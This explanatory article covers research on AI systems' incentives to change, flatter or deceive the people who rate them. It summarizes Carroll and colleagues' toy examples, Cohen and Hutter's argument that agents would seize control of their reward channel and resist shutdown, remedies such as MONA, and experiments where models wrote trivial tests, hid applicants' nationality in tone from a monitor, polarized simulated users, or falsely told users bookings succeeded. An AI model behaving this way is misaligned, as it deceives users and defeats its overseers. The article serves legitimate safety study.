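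A system that maximizes Bob's evaluations at the time will convert him, because that earns 100 rather than 30, even though the original Bob would have rated the result −300. Over H steps, constant influence earns 100 × (H − 2) and inaction earns 10 × H. With two steps, influence earns 0 and inaction earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. From three steps on, influence earns more, and over ten steps it earns 800 against 100. This threshold agrees with the paper's main text, but two tables in the appendix imply that influence becomes the better choice with fewer steps, which doesn't fit these payoffs.

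Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Take a setting without chance events in which the person has two possible cognitive states and a change from the first to the second is permanent. Suppose that, once changed, she can give a higher average reward per step in the long run than the system could ever get from her unchanged. Then a system that maximizes her evaluations at the time has an incentive to change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. The change costs something once and pays at every later step, so a long enough future repays any finite cost. (Bob falls just outside the theorem, because he reverts when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar.)

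In the theorem, the premise about changing people holds only if the changed person is easier to please on average, indefinitely. A drug that delights her for a week and then leaves her emotionally flat would not meet this condition.

"Incentive" has a wider meaning here than in the diagrams. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy makes her evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This includes influence that is only a side effect. For example, a system whose only objective was to behave as randomly as possible would have an incentive to influence people if random behaviour happened to change them. Bob's case fits both meanings because the change in him is also what raises the reward.

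All the numbers are invented. Carroll and colleagues chose values that someone like Bob might plausibly give if asked in each state. They present the examples as proof that such failures are possible. Only empirical research can show how many people resemble Bob, and over what period.

### Whose evaluation should count

Never influencing Bob is the best policy by his original reward function, but always influencing him is the best policy by the one he has after he is converted. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have.

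One could argue that the system is right to convert Bob, since he has one bad day and then enjoys all the others. Carroll and colleagues answer that this adds one Bob's displeasure to another Bob's pleasure as if both were measured on the same scale, and that it assumes how well a life goes is the sum of its moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Or perhaps −100 is too small a penalty, and a Bob who really hated the idea would choose a figure that grew with the number of steps ahead. But the converted Bob could then raise his own figure in response, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

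Always siding with the original person doesn't work either. In the appendix example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more of them, including when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least hesitate to say the same about Diana, and no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two differently. The judgment of whether a change is good for someone therefore has to come from outside the model.

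The timing of the rating also matters. Suppose there is only one step, and Bob evaluates it afterwards. If the system influenced him, he is now a conspiracy theorist and rates the step +100. If the system did nothing, he rates it +10. Influencing him now earns the higher reward even over a single step, whereas it earned the lower one when Bob judged the same step beforehand. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to RLHF, in which annotators compare finished replies. They suggest training may teach a model to win annotators over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. A frozen reward model can pass on these swayed judgements.

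But to win that kind of rating, a reply only needs to sway the annotator until she clicks, so a brief lift in mood or a false impression is enough. The one-step argument is therefore good evidence of an incentive to flatter and mislead, but much weaker evidence of an incentive to change what people want permanently.

### Optimizing what people wanted at the start

If rewarding a system based on people's current evaluations gives it a reason to change those people, an obvious alternative is to record what they want at the start and optimize for that. This works for Bob if the recording comes before the conspiracy theories, because the original Bob wants the system to do nothing.

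If the recording is made after his views have changed, the system should keep showing him the material indefinitely. If some chance event then returns him to his old outlook, he will hate the material, but the best policy is still to convert him again because his current opinion doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It might keep encouraging those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Making a new recording every few months may not help, because someone the system has kept as a conspiracy theorist will sincerely ask it to continue.

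Optimizing for a person's original preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet, which he comes to dislike, and then keeps him one even though he now rates his life at −10 per step. His change of preference is a side effect of fulfilling his original ambition and doesn't increase the system's reward.

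Carroll and colleagues describe a less dramatic case in a cooking game, which they reason through without training an agent to play it. A person and a robot make soup together. Each dish needs three onions in the pot and one plate, and scores 25 points. The person also gets a little enjoyment from whichever task she likes, and doing a task makes her like it more. If she starts out caring only about plates, delivering one onion to the pot moves her halfway to caring only about onions.

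A robot that maximizes her enjoyment at the time has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions. Each dish takes three onions but only one plate, so an onion lover can get up to 2 more points of enjoyment from it than a plate lover. A robot that maximizes her original preferences has a reason to keep her from ever picking up an onion, in case she finds she likes carrying them.

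### Which change would be cheapest

The first kitchen robot steers the player toward onions because a person who likes onions is easier to please. A system that could change a person in any way might make her a fanatic, who intensely wants one thing that the system can supply with almost no effort, or a yes-man, who agrees to whatever it proposes.

Small details of the reward determine which fanatic the system would choose. Suppose the woman who wants to finish her novel has an assistant that gets points for how fully she achieves her goal, whatever that goal is. If the assistant can't change her goal, doubling the points for novels makes no difference to how it should help her. If it can, doubling them might make it worth keeping her a novelist instead of turning her into someone who wants only to watch serials. A developer could test for this by rescaling the points in ways that ought not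 to matter. If the system began steering people toward different goals, that would show it was choosing their goals for them.

The test fails if the system turns the woman into a yes-man. However the developer sets the points, the system can propose whatever scores best, and she will agree that this is what she wants. The best person to create stays the same, so rescaling the points reveals nothing. Her feedback is also less informative than that of a fanatic for serials, who will at least complain when the serials stop. A yes-man approves of everything, so the developer can't learn from her approval what the system did.

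Neither change would necessarily be the easiest to make in practice. These models don't show how hard it is to change an actual person, because the modeller sets that difficulty by hand. A system whose rewards lie days or weeks ahead would favour changes that a few sentences can produce, such as lifting the person's mood or making the person a little more willing to defer to it. Growing deference is a small step toward becoming a yes-man, and from outside it can look the same as trust the assistant has earned.

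### Bypassing the person

A sufficiently capable agent might leave the person unchanged and take over the channel that carries her rating to the machine, from a tap on a screen to a number in a database. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have an incentive to control how its reward is delivered. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had earlier warned that putting a human in the reward loop gives an agent an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get reward.

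Suppose a user rates an agent from 1 to 10 on her phone, and the agent has to work out what its reward depends on. It might depend on her being pleased, or on the number that arrives, whoever enters it. So far the high numbers have come when she was pleased, so the evidence fits both hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the idea that the sending of the reward was what satisfied us. But the agent could test the first hypothesis by getting a 10 entered without pleasing her, and its reward would be 10, because the arriving number is its reward. An agent that plans for reward would then have good reason to control the phone and to stop anyone from taking it back.

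In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent that expected people to shut it down for tampering would first hide its intentions and gather power, much like the AI in Bostrom's account of a treacherous turn.

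The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent chooses its actions for the reward it expects them to bring.
- It thinks of the second hypothesis and has no strong built-in leaning against it.
- Testing the hypothesis costs little compared with what the agent might gain.
- Some of its possible actions reach the reward channel. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, notes that this fails for a simple AI with restricted actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones.
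- It can defeat the people who try to stop it. In the same summary, the assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one if winning is possible.

Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target applies to the first assumption, and Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists it among the questions for Cohen. A chatbot that has picked up pleasing habits isn't investigating where its reward comes from, and it may receive no reward after training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that a trained agent keeps acting to maximize the rewards its training led it to expect, even if they never come, but whether trained agents try to maximize reward is the point in dispute.

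The test with the phone also depends on what the agent already values. An agent that cares about the incoming number learns from the forged 10 that forging works, but one that has come to care about the user being pleased would regard the same 10 as a false reading.

Some learners may have no such incentive even if they maximize reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a theoretical agent that, given one formal assumption, eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward. In the diagrams, this means no directed path runs from its actions through the outside world to its reward. The danger therefore depends on both how capable the agent is and how its designers connect it to its reward.

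Forging ratings may also be harder than earning them dishonestly. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, the supplement to an essay on how ordinary training might lead to an AI takeover, considers a hypothetical AI that could edit its logs, fake its evaluators' scores or bribe an employee. It rates these as more speculative than exploiting the evaluators' biases, because people would treat a forged score as a blatant violation, good security might make opportunities rare, and manipulating the evaluators might be easier. Real systems do forge scores when the scoring code is within easy reach, as METR found, but a company's ratings database should be much better protected.

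If Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are right, an agent that wants only a high reward is less likely to use the electrode. An agent able to operate on someone's brain could almost certainly enter its own ratings, so it would have no need to operate. The operation makes sense for an agent like Bostrom's, which values the person's being pleased, or for one that can't forge its reward and can raise it only through that person. Better security around the ratings would therefore stop the forgery but leave the rater as the easiest part of the reward process to change.

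## Designs meant to remove the incentive

A machine can have an incentive to change a person only if a causal path runs from its actions, through the person, to its reward. A designer who cuts that path removes the incentive, no matter how capable the machine becomes. Everitt and colleagues prefer this to guarding or encrypting the reward, because they expect a sufficiently capable machine to get around most defenses. However, researchers developed many of these designs for rewards that come from a computer program, and some of their assumptions fail when the reward comes from a human rater.

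### Judging plans by today's standards

An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up the rewards it expects to receive. Future rewards come from whatever reward function is in place at the time, so the agent can gain by installing one that gives higher rewards. Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2007 while designing machines that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution, now known as current-reward-function optimization, has the machine simulate where a plan would lead and score the whole simulated future with its current reward function.

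Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, Θ_t the settings of the reward function R at that step, and k the present step. The ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps, while Schmidhuber's agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). Future settings don't appear in the second sum, so Schmidhuber's agent gains nothing by changing them to give higher rewards.

An agent's future settings will still guide its future actions, though, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to stop anyone from correcting it. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe another version that plans as if its present settings would control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the settings squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds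 as intended.

This second version is safe only if the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world solely through the agent's own actions. A person's standards can't be private in the way a computer setting can, because she acts on them too. Suppose an assistant scores its plans by the woman's present wish to finish her novel. If she would write faster once she cared about nothing else, a plan to make her care about nothing else would score well because of the pages she would write, and the design doesn't prevent this.

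In practice, a person also can't judge millions of simulated futures, as a program can, so the developer would have to use a frozen model of the person's judgements instead. That model would lock in whatever that person wanted when the developer made it.

A fixed standard also doesn't stop the assistant from convincing the user that a broken program works. Everitt and colleagues discuss a 2012 proposal by Hibbard to address this by scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An assistant that believed the program was broken would then score badly even if the user was delighted. But the reward function must read those beliefs correctly from the system's internal state, or the agent may find internal states that the reward function misreads.

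### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

If nobody can write down what a person wants, a machine could learn it from her as it works, but it might then steer what it learns toward an easy goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if it allows this. They mention a program that asks a user for a secret password and is rewarded when she types the right one, which gives it a reason to tell her the password.

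In the formal definition, a learning process takes the full history of the agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it arrives at, weighted by those probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker earns 10 points if the goal is banking, and becoming a doctor earns 1 point if the goal is medicine. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother and earns 10 points. It learns nothing from her answer, because it chose its own goal when it chose whom to ask.

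Rigging can even lead an agent to act against every goal it might adopt. If asking the mother loses the child 2 points whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because 10 − 2 = 8 beats the 1 point it would get after asking its father. Yet asking the father would score higher under either goal, with 10 points instead of 8 if the goal is banking and 1 instead of −1 if it is medicine.

Now suppose that, as far as the child knows, all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Asking either parent gives the child an even chance of each career and an expected 5.5 points, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, which parent the child asks still determines its career.

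In one chess example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, the goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

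Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Given a history h, the probability of a reward function R must equal the sum of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h) over all possible environments μ. The agent's actions can change only the second factor, which represents its knowledge of which environment it is in. The career example meets this condition if the parents always agree.

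It's unclear what the fixed fact would be for a person. The novelist sincerely says she wants the novel when asked in the morning, while she's fresh, and a serial when asked late in the evening. An assistant could choose which answer it gets by choosing when to ask.

One fix is to define the assistant's goal by the answers the person would have given if it had followed some harmless policy, such as staying silent, so that its actual behaviour can't change its goal. But Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the person would not have made it under the harmless policy. For example, if the assistant's behaviour shocks the person into objecting, the objection doesn't count, because the person would not have made it if the assistant had stayed silent.

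### Staying uncertain about what people want

In an assistance game, a person and a machine pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine treats what she does and says as evidence about the goal. Her approval is no longer the reward, so the machine gains nothing from an undeserved top rating. Everitt and colleagues classify assistance games as a kind of uninfluenceable learning. Under assumptions much like those above, the machine's only reason to influence her feedback is to make it more informative.

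Suppose a user gives good replies a top rating 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, and the assistant starts out thinking its reply is equally likely to be good or bad. A top rating raises the probability that the reply was good to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If the assistant has flattered her, and knows that flattery makes her give bad replies a top rating 90% of the time too, the probability stays at 50%, and the assistant loses the information the rating would have given. But if its model of her leaves out the effect of flattery, it will still put the probability at 82%. It will then be wrong about what she wants, without planning to deceive anyone.

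The designers have to supply that model, because the machine never observes what the user really wants and so can't learn the model from her feedback alone. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't describe feedback the machine has corrupted. A machine with a bad model may also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. A strong incentive to gather information can be dangerous too. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences.

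The guarantee also assumes that her goal doesn't change. If months of conversation can change what she really wants, and the machine's reward follows the change, then its actions can again affect its reward through her. Even if the machine is uncertain about her goal, it still benefits from giving her an easier one.

### Separating the rating from the act

People can also give decoupled feedback, which means rating hypothetical cases instead of what the machine has just done to them. For example, an assistant might send one reply and ask the user to rate a different one. A flattering reply may still cheer her up, but her good mood then raises the rating of the other reply, so training gives the flattering one no special credit.

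Decoupling prevents an action from affecting its own rating. The electrode is the clearest case, because a person would judge the proposal to implant it before it altered her brain, and would presumably turn it down. The method helps much less with a text chatbot. Reading a hypothetical reply is almost the same experience as receiving it, so any flattery in the text influences the user while she rates it. Decoupling also works best when a change in the user affects all her ratings about equally. If a chatty assistant has taught her to like chattiness, she will rate chatty hypothetical replies higher too.

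A developer can instead leave the training objective alone and give the rater a helper, a second AI that could run the code, check the claims and point out flattery before she gives her rating. This makes false impressions harder to create, but the assistant can still influence her, because its reply still reaches her and her rating still sets the reward. The helper protects her beliefs better than her standards. It can show her that a program fails a test, but that won't change her rating if she has stopped caring about failed tests. A helper that learns from her approval also has the same incentive to please her as the assistant it is checking.

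### Withholding credit for changes in the person

The designs so far protect the standard or the feedback. Another option is to let the person change but not reward the machine for it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take this approach to parts of the world they call delicate, meaning that they are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since few people would trust a company to specify which ones its recommender system should promote.

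Their path-specific objective measures how much an action would raise the reward if the delicate part developed as it would under some default action. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into the delicate part from the agent's actions and the rest of the world. The arrow from the delicate part to the reward can stay.

Suppose a rating is the sum of points for the code and points for the user's mood. A plain reply gets 6 for code and 0 for mood, while a flattering reply with worse code gets 4 and 3. Ordinary training rewards the flattering reply more, by 7 to 6. If mood is the delicate part and the default is a neutral reply that doesn't affect it, the plain reply scores higher under the path-specific objective, by 6 to 4. This objective also gives the assistant no credit for the pleasure that working code gives the user.

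The assistant now has no incentive to change her mood, but it may still do so as a side effect of something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when influenced from many directions. But they say that proving stability is an open problem. Carroll and colleagues argue that many real domains do not look stable, citing a simulated recommender system from the same 2022 paper.

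The default is also hard to estimate, because nobody observes how a user's mood would have developed under a reply she never got. Experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so the developer needs a causal model of the person. An error in that model can restore the incentive. For example, if the model counts points that came from her mood as points for the code, training will reward flattery again.

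### How far ahead training looks

A simpler remedy is to shorten the optimization horizon. In the theorem of Carroll and colleagues, changing a person increased the system's total reward once it looked far enough ahead for the later gains to exceed the reward lost in making the change.

The same thing can happen within one conversation. Suppose a user rates each reply out of 10 and gives honest replies a 6. If the assistant spends its first two replies lowering her expectations, she rates those 3 but rates every later reply 8. Over n replies, the ratings total 6n if the assistant is honest throughout and 8n − 10 if it lowers her expectations first. The totals are equal at five replies, and at ten they are 60 and 70. If training credits each reply only with its own rating, the assistant never learns to lower her expectations, because a 3 is worse than a 6.

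But a short horizon doesn't remove an incentive when the reward is immediate. If a flattering reply gets a 7 and an honest one gets a 6, a system that looks only one reply ahead will flatter, even when this lowers its later ratings. Suppose the user sees through the flattery and gives every later reply a 4. Over ten replies, opening with flattery gets a total of 7 + 9 × 4 = 43, while honesty gets 60. A system that looks ahead over all ten replies would wait until the last one to flatter, when it has no later ratings to lose.

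Clickbait follows this pattern, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence while making another worthwhile, and no single horizon is safe against every kind.

The definition of a step also matters. If the user gives a single rating at the end of the conversation, even a system that formally looks only one step ahead has an incentive to talk down her expectations, just as there was an incentive to convert Bob when he rated the step afterwards.

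### MONA

A system that optimizes only its next reply is not much use for a project that takes weeks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to keep the safety of a short horizon without giving up long-term plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens.

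The agent can still learn a plan with many steps, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. In the earlier example, talking down a user's expectations would have to look like a good idea to the overseer when the assistant does it, because the higher ratings that follow would not add to the reward for that step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in the causal diagram, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the present approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

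They tested the method in three artificial settings, using the same feedback for MONA and for ordinary training.

A language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on separate, better tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code.

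**Hiding information.** The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

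In a small grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents with a longer horizon blocked the camera with one box and scored with both boxes. The MONA agent scored once, as intended. When the experimenters made the approval scores less accurate, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but at some horizons it still performed well without cheating.

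The first setting comes closest to an AI that changes its own judge, since the tests the model wrote were later used to grade it. But none of the three settings had a human rater whose mood or standards could shift, so the results support using the method against planned cheating in general but are little evidence about whether it would work with people. The experimenters also had to tell the programming model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. In the loan setting, they once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the nationality. They think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality, so the monitor may not have caused it to hide it.

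A further test by Farquhar and colleagues is more relevant to pleasing people. They replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with a real result. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its score became the approval. The cheating returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. If approval depends on actual outcomes, the agent can earn it by influencing whoever produces those outcomes. A company that trained an assistant on whether users came back the next month would make the same mistake, because the assistant could earn approval by influencing the users.

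Flattery and long-term influence are hard to deal with together. MONA cannot fix flattery, because a single reply is enough to flatter someone. Farquhar and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated outcome of an answer before they judge it. A user who sees a recommended laptop fail is less likely to praise the recommendation. But MONA forbids showing raters outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues would rather combine MONA with helpers for the rater. Helpers bring some of the problem back. If an overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do, traders who spot the applicant's nationality hidden in the summary can profit by betting on success, without telling the overseer why.

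MONA also limits performance, since an agent can't learn a brilliant plan if no overseer would recognize it as brilliant. Its developers meant it for systems that people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

### Eight objectives compared

Even a designer who knew exactly how a person would change would have to decide which version of that person should judge the results. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers by working out the best policy under each in a few small examples. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life.

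| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Unwanted influence it permits | Is doing nothing optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob | For Derek, not for Bob |
| Final reward | That of the person at the end | Converts Bob; makes Derek a poet | For neither |
| Initial reward | That of the person at the start | Makes Derek a poet; keeps Bob converted if he starts that way | For the original Bob, not for Derek |
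| Natural shifts reward | That of the person as she would have developed without the system | Makes Derek a poet | For Bob, not for Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how she develops | None | For both |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Makes Derek a poet; keeps Bob converted if he starts that way | For the original Bob, not for Derek |
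| Privileged reward | That of one version the designers choose | Depends on the choice; the ambitious Derek becomes a poet | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | That of every version she could become, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | None in these two cases | For both |

Carroll and colleagues made their own judgments about what is unwanted, and they say readers may disagree. But the pattern doesn't depend much on any one judgment. Six of the objectives can push someone into a life he will hate or into beliefs he would have rejected. The other two avoid this mostly by making the system do nothing.

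ParetoUD is the most interesting of the eight because it doesn't forbid influence itself. The system considers only policies that no version of the person would rate below inaction, and it picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. In the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list results, it departs from the default only once. In that example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system makes him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

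The veto is also very broad, because every version of the person that the system could bring about holds it. If a mathematics tutor could turn a student into someone who hated mathematics, that possible student could veto the lessons, even if the tutor would never do it.

### What a system that cannot influence people can do

Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the person may be the main reason to build a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A student who has learned to write proofs judges proofs differently, but under the constrained objective, a tutor would have to leave him judging them as he would have without any lessons. Under the natural shifts objective, an adviser who talks a client out of a bad investment would score badly if the client would otherwise have kept wanting to make it.

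Consolation is harder still, because its whole purpose is to change how the person feels. Suppose a user writes to an assistant on the night after her father's funeral. If the design treats her mood as a delicate part of the world, a kind reply earns no more credit than an equally accurate cold one. A developer who wants the kind reply has to let the assistant gain by making her feel better, which also restores the incentive to flatter her. Allowing comfort while forbidding flattery requires a judgement about which changes in a person are legitimate, and none of these designs can supply it.

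## Training experiments with artificial learners

An incentive to change people does harm only if a system learns to act on it. Since 2020, several groups have tested whether learning systems do this. They train the systems on simulated users whose tastes or ratings respond to what the system does. The experimenters write the rule for how these users change, and every result depends heavily on that rule.

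### Recommenders that could move their users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that are supposed to ignore the future. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists in the task but the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. They wanted to know what could make a learner start acting on such an incentive.

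In one test, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point immediately but adds a full point to the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The experimenters had the agent count only the current round's points, so it should defect. An agent that cooperates is like an assistant that lowers a user's expectations, accepting poor ratings now to get better ones later.

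Ordinary agents did defect. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Agents that had cooperated earlier were now benefiting from it, so the selection step favoured them. A company could create a similar loop by releasing several versions of an assistant, keeping whichever had the happiest users after a month, and starting again from that version.

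Even without selection, a simple learner that counted only the current round's reward cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so the rounds in which it cooperated tended to include a bonus earned by cooperating in the round before. The learner credited that bonus to its current move instead. Giving a system a one-step optimization horizon may therefore not stop it from learning to exploit the later effects of its actions.

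Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender that learned to predict clicks. The simulation was designed so that showing an article always increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users visited more often the more they liked the top article. The recommender could become more accurate by predicting better, by changing people's interests, or by losing the people it predicted badly. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Ordinary training also shifted users' interests, because the simulation guaranteed some shift. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused the larger shift only if accuracy was above about 60%.

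Average approval can rise because dissatisfied users have left, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

As a remedy, the experimenters rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that when one learner invested in a copy, another got the benefit. This reduced cooperation in the small tests to nearly normal levels in most conditions, but it didn't work well for the news recommender.

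A recommender that plans ahead has a more direct reason to change its users' preferences. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained one to make 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and rewarded it for clicks. A simulated "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

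The recommender's only inputs were the articles it had shown and the user's clicks. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter trying left-wing and centrist articles to find out their politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it had no way to polarize, got recommendations that matched their initial tastes. This contrast strongly suggests that the recommender showed opposing articles in response to the polarization rule. It also used the strategy on four kinds of user that were not in its training.

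Yet the manipulative strategy earned little more reward than a crude recommender that chose at random for the first third and then stuck with the best-performing source. This may be partly because the crude recommender's random choices polarized some users by accident. Repeated training still produced the manipulative strategy, so a system can evidently learn to change people even when a strategy not aimed at changing them would earn about as much.

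Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, gave their simulated users a more elaborate psychology, adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. A user who expects to see mostly one kind of content drifts toward liking it, because that preference is more convenient, but she also gives weight to what she likes now. Preferences were positions on a circle, and users started near 130 degrees. They made users' choices less random around two other positions, so a recommender could get more engagement from people it had moved there. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

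They compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that maximized engagement over the whole interaction. They scored the content each user chose by her preferences at the time, her original preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender. The training objectives of two other systems, labeled "penalized" in the table, also included the second and third scores.

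| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the most engaged users, but what they consumed had slightly negative value by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters judged the penalized systems by the same scores they had trained them on.

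A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer them from past choices, assuming a known link between what people want and what they choose. When tested on the true simulated users, a penalized recommender trained with this model had a three-score total of 15.52, close to the 16.05 achieved with the users' actual preferences. The inferred preferences were less useful for measuring harm. For the unpenalized long-term recommender, the total based on them was 8.91, while the true total was 6.33, although it still ranked below the penalized one.

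### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose from existing content, a chatbot can write whatever will please a particular user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns directly from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and put it in four kinds of conversation, each one or two exchanges long.

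| Task | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user of a therapy chatbot is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error she can't see | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk her out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, because the simulation then gives her a good experience | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
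| A user asks a political question that reveals her own view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 different opening situations. In most tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini did both in the task about trying something harmful, because Llama was not realistic enough.

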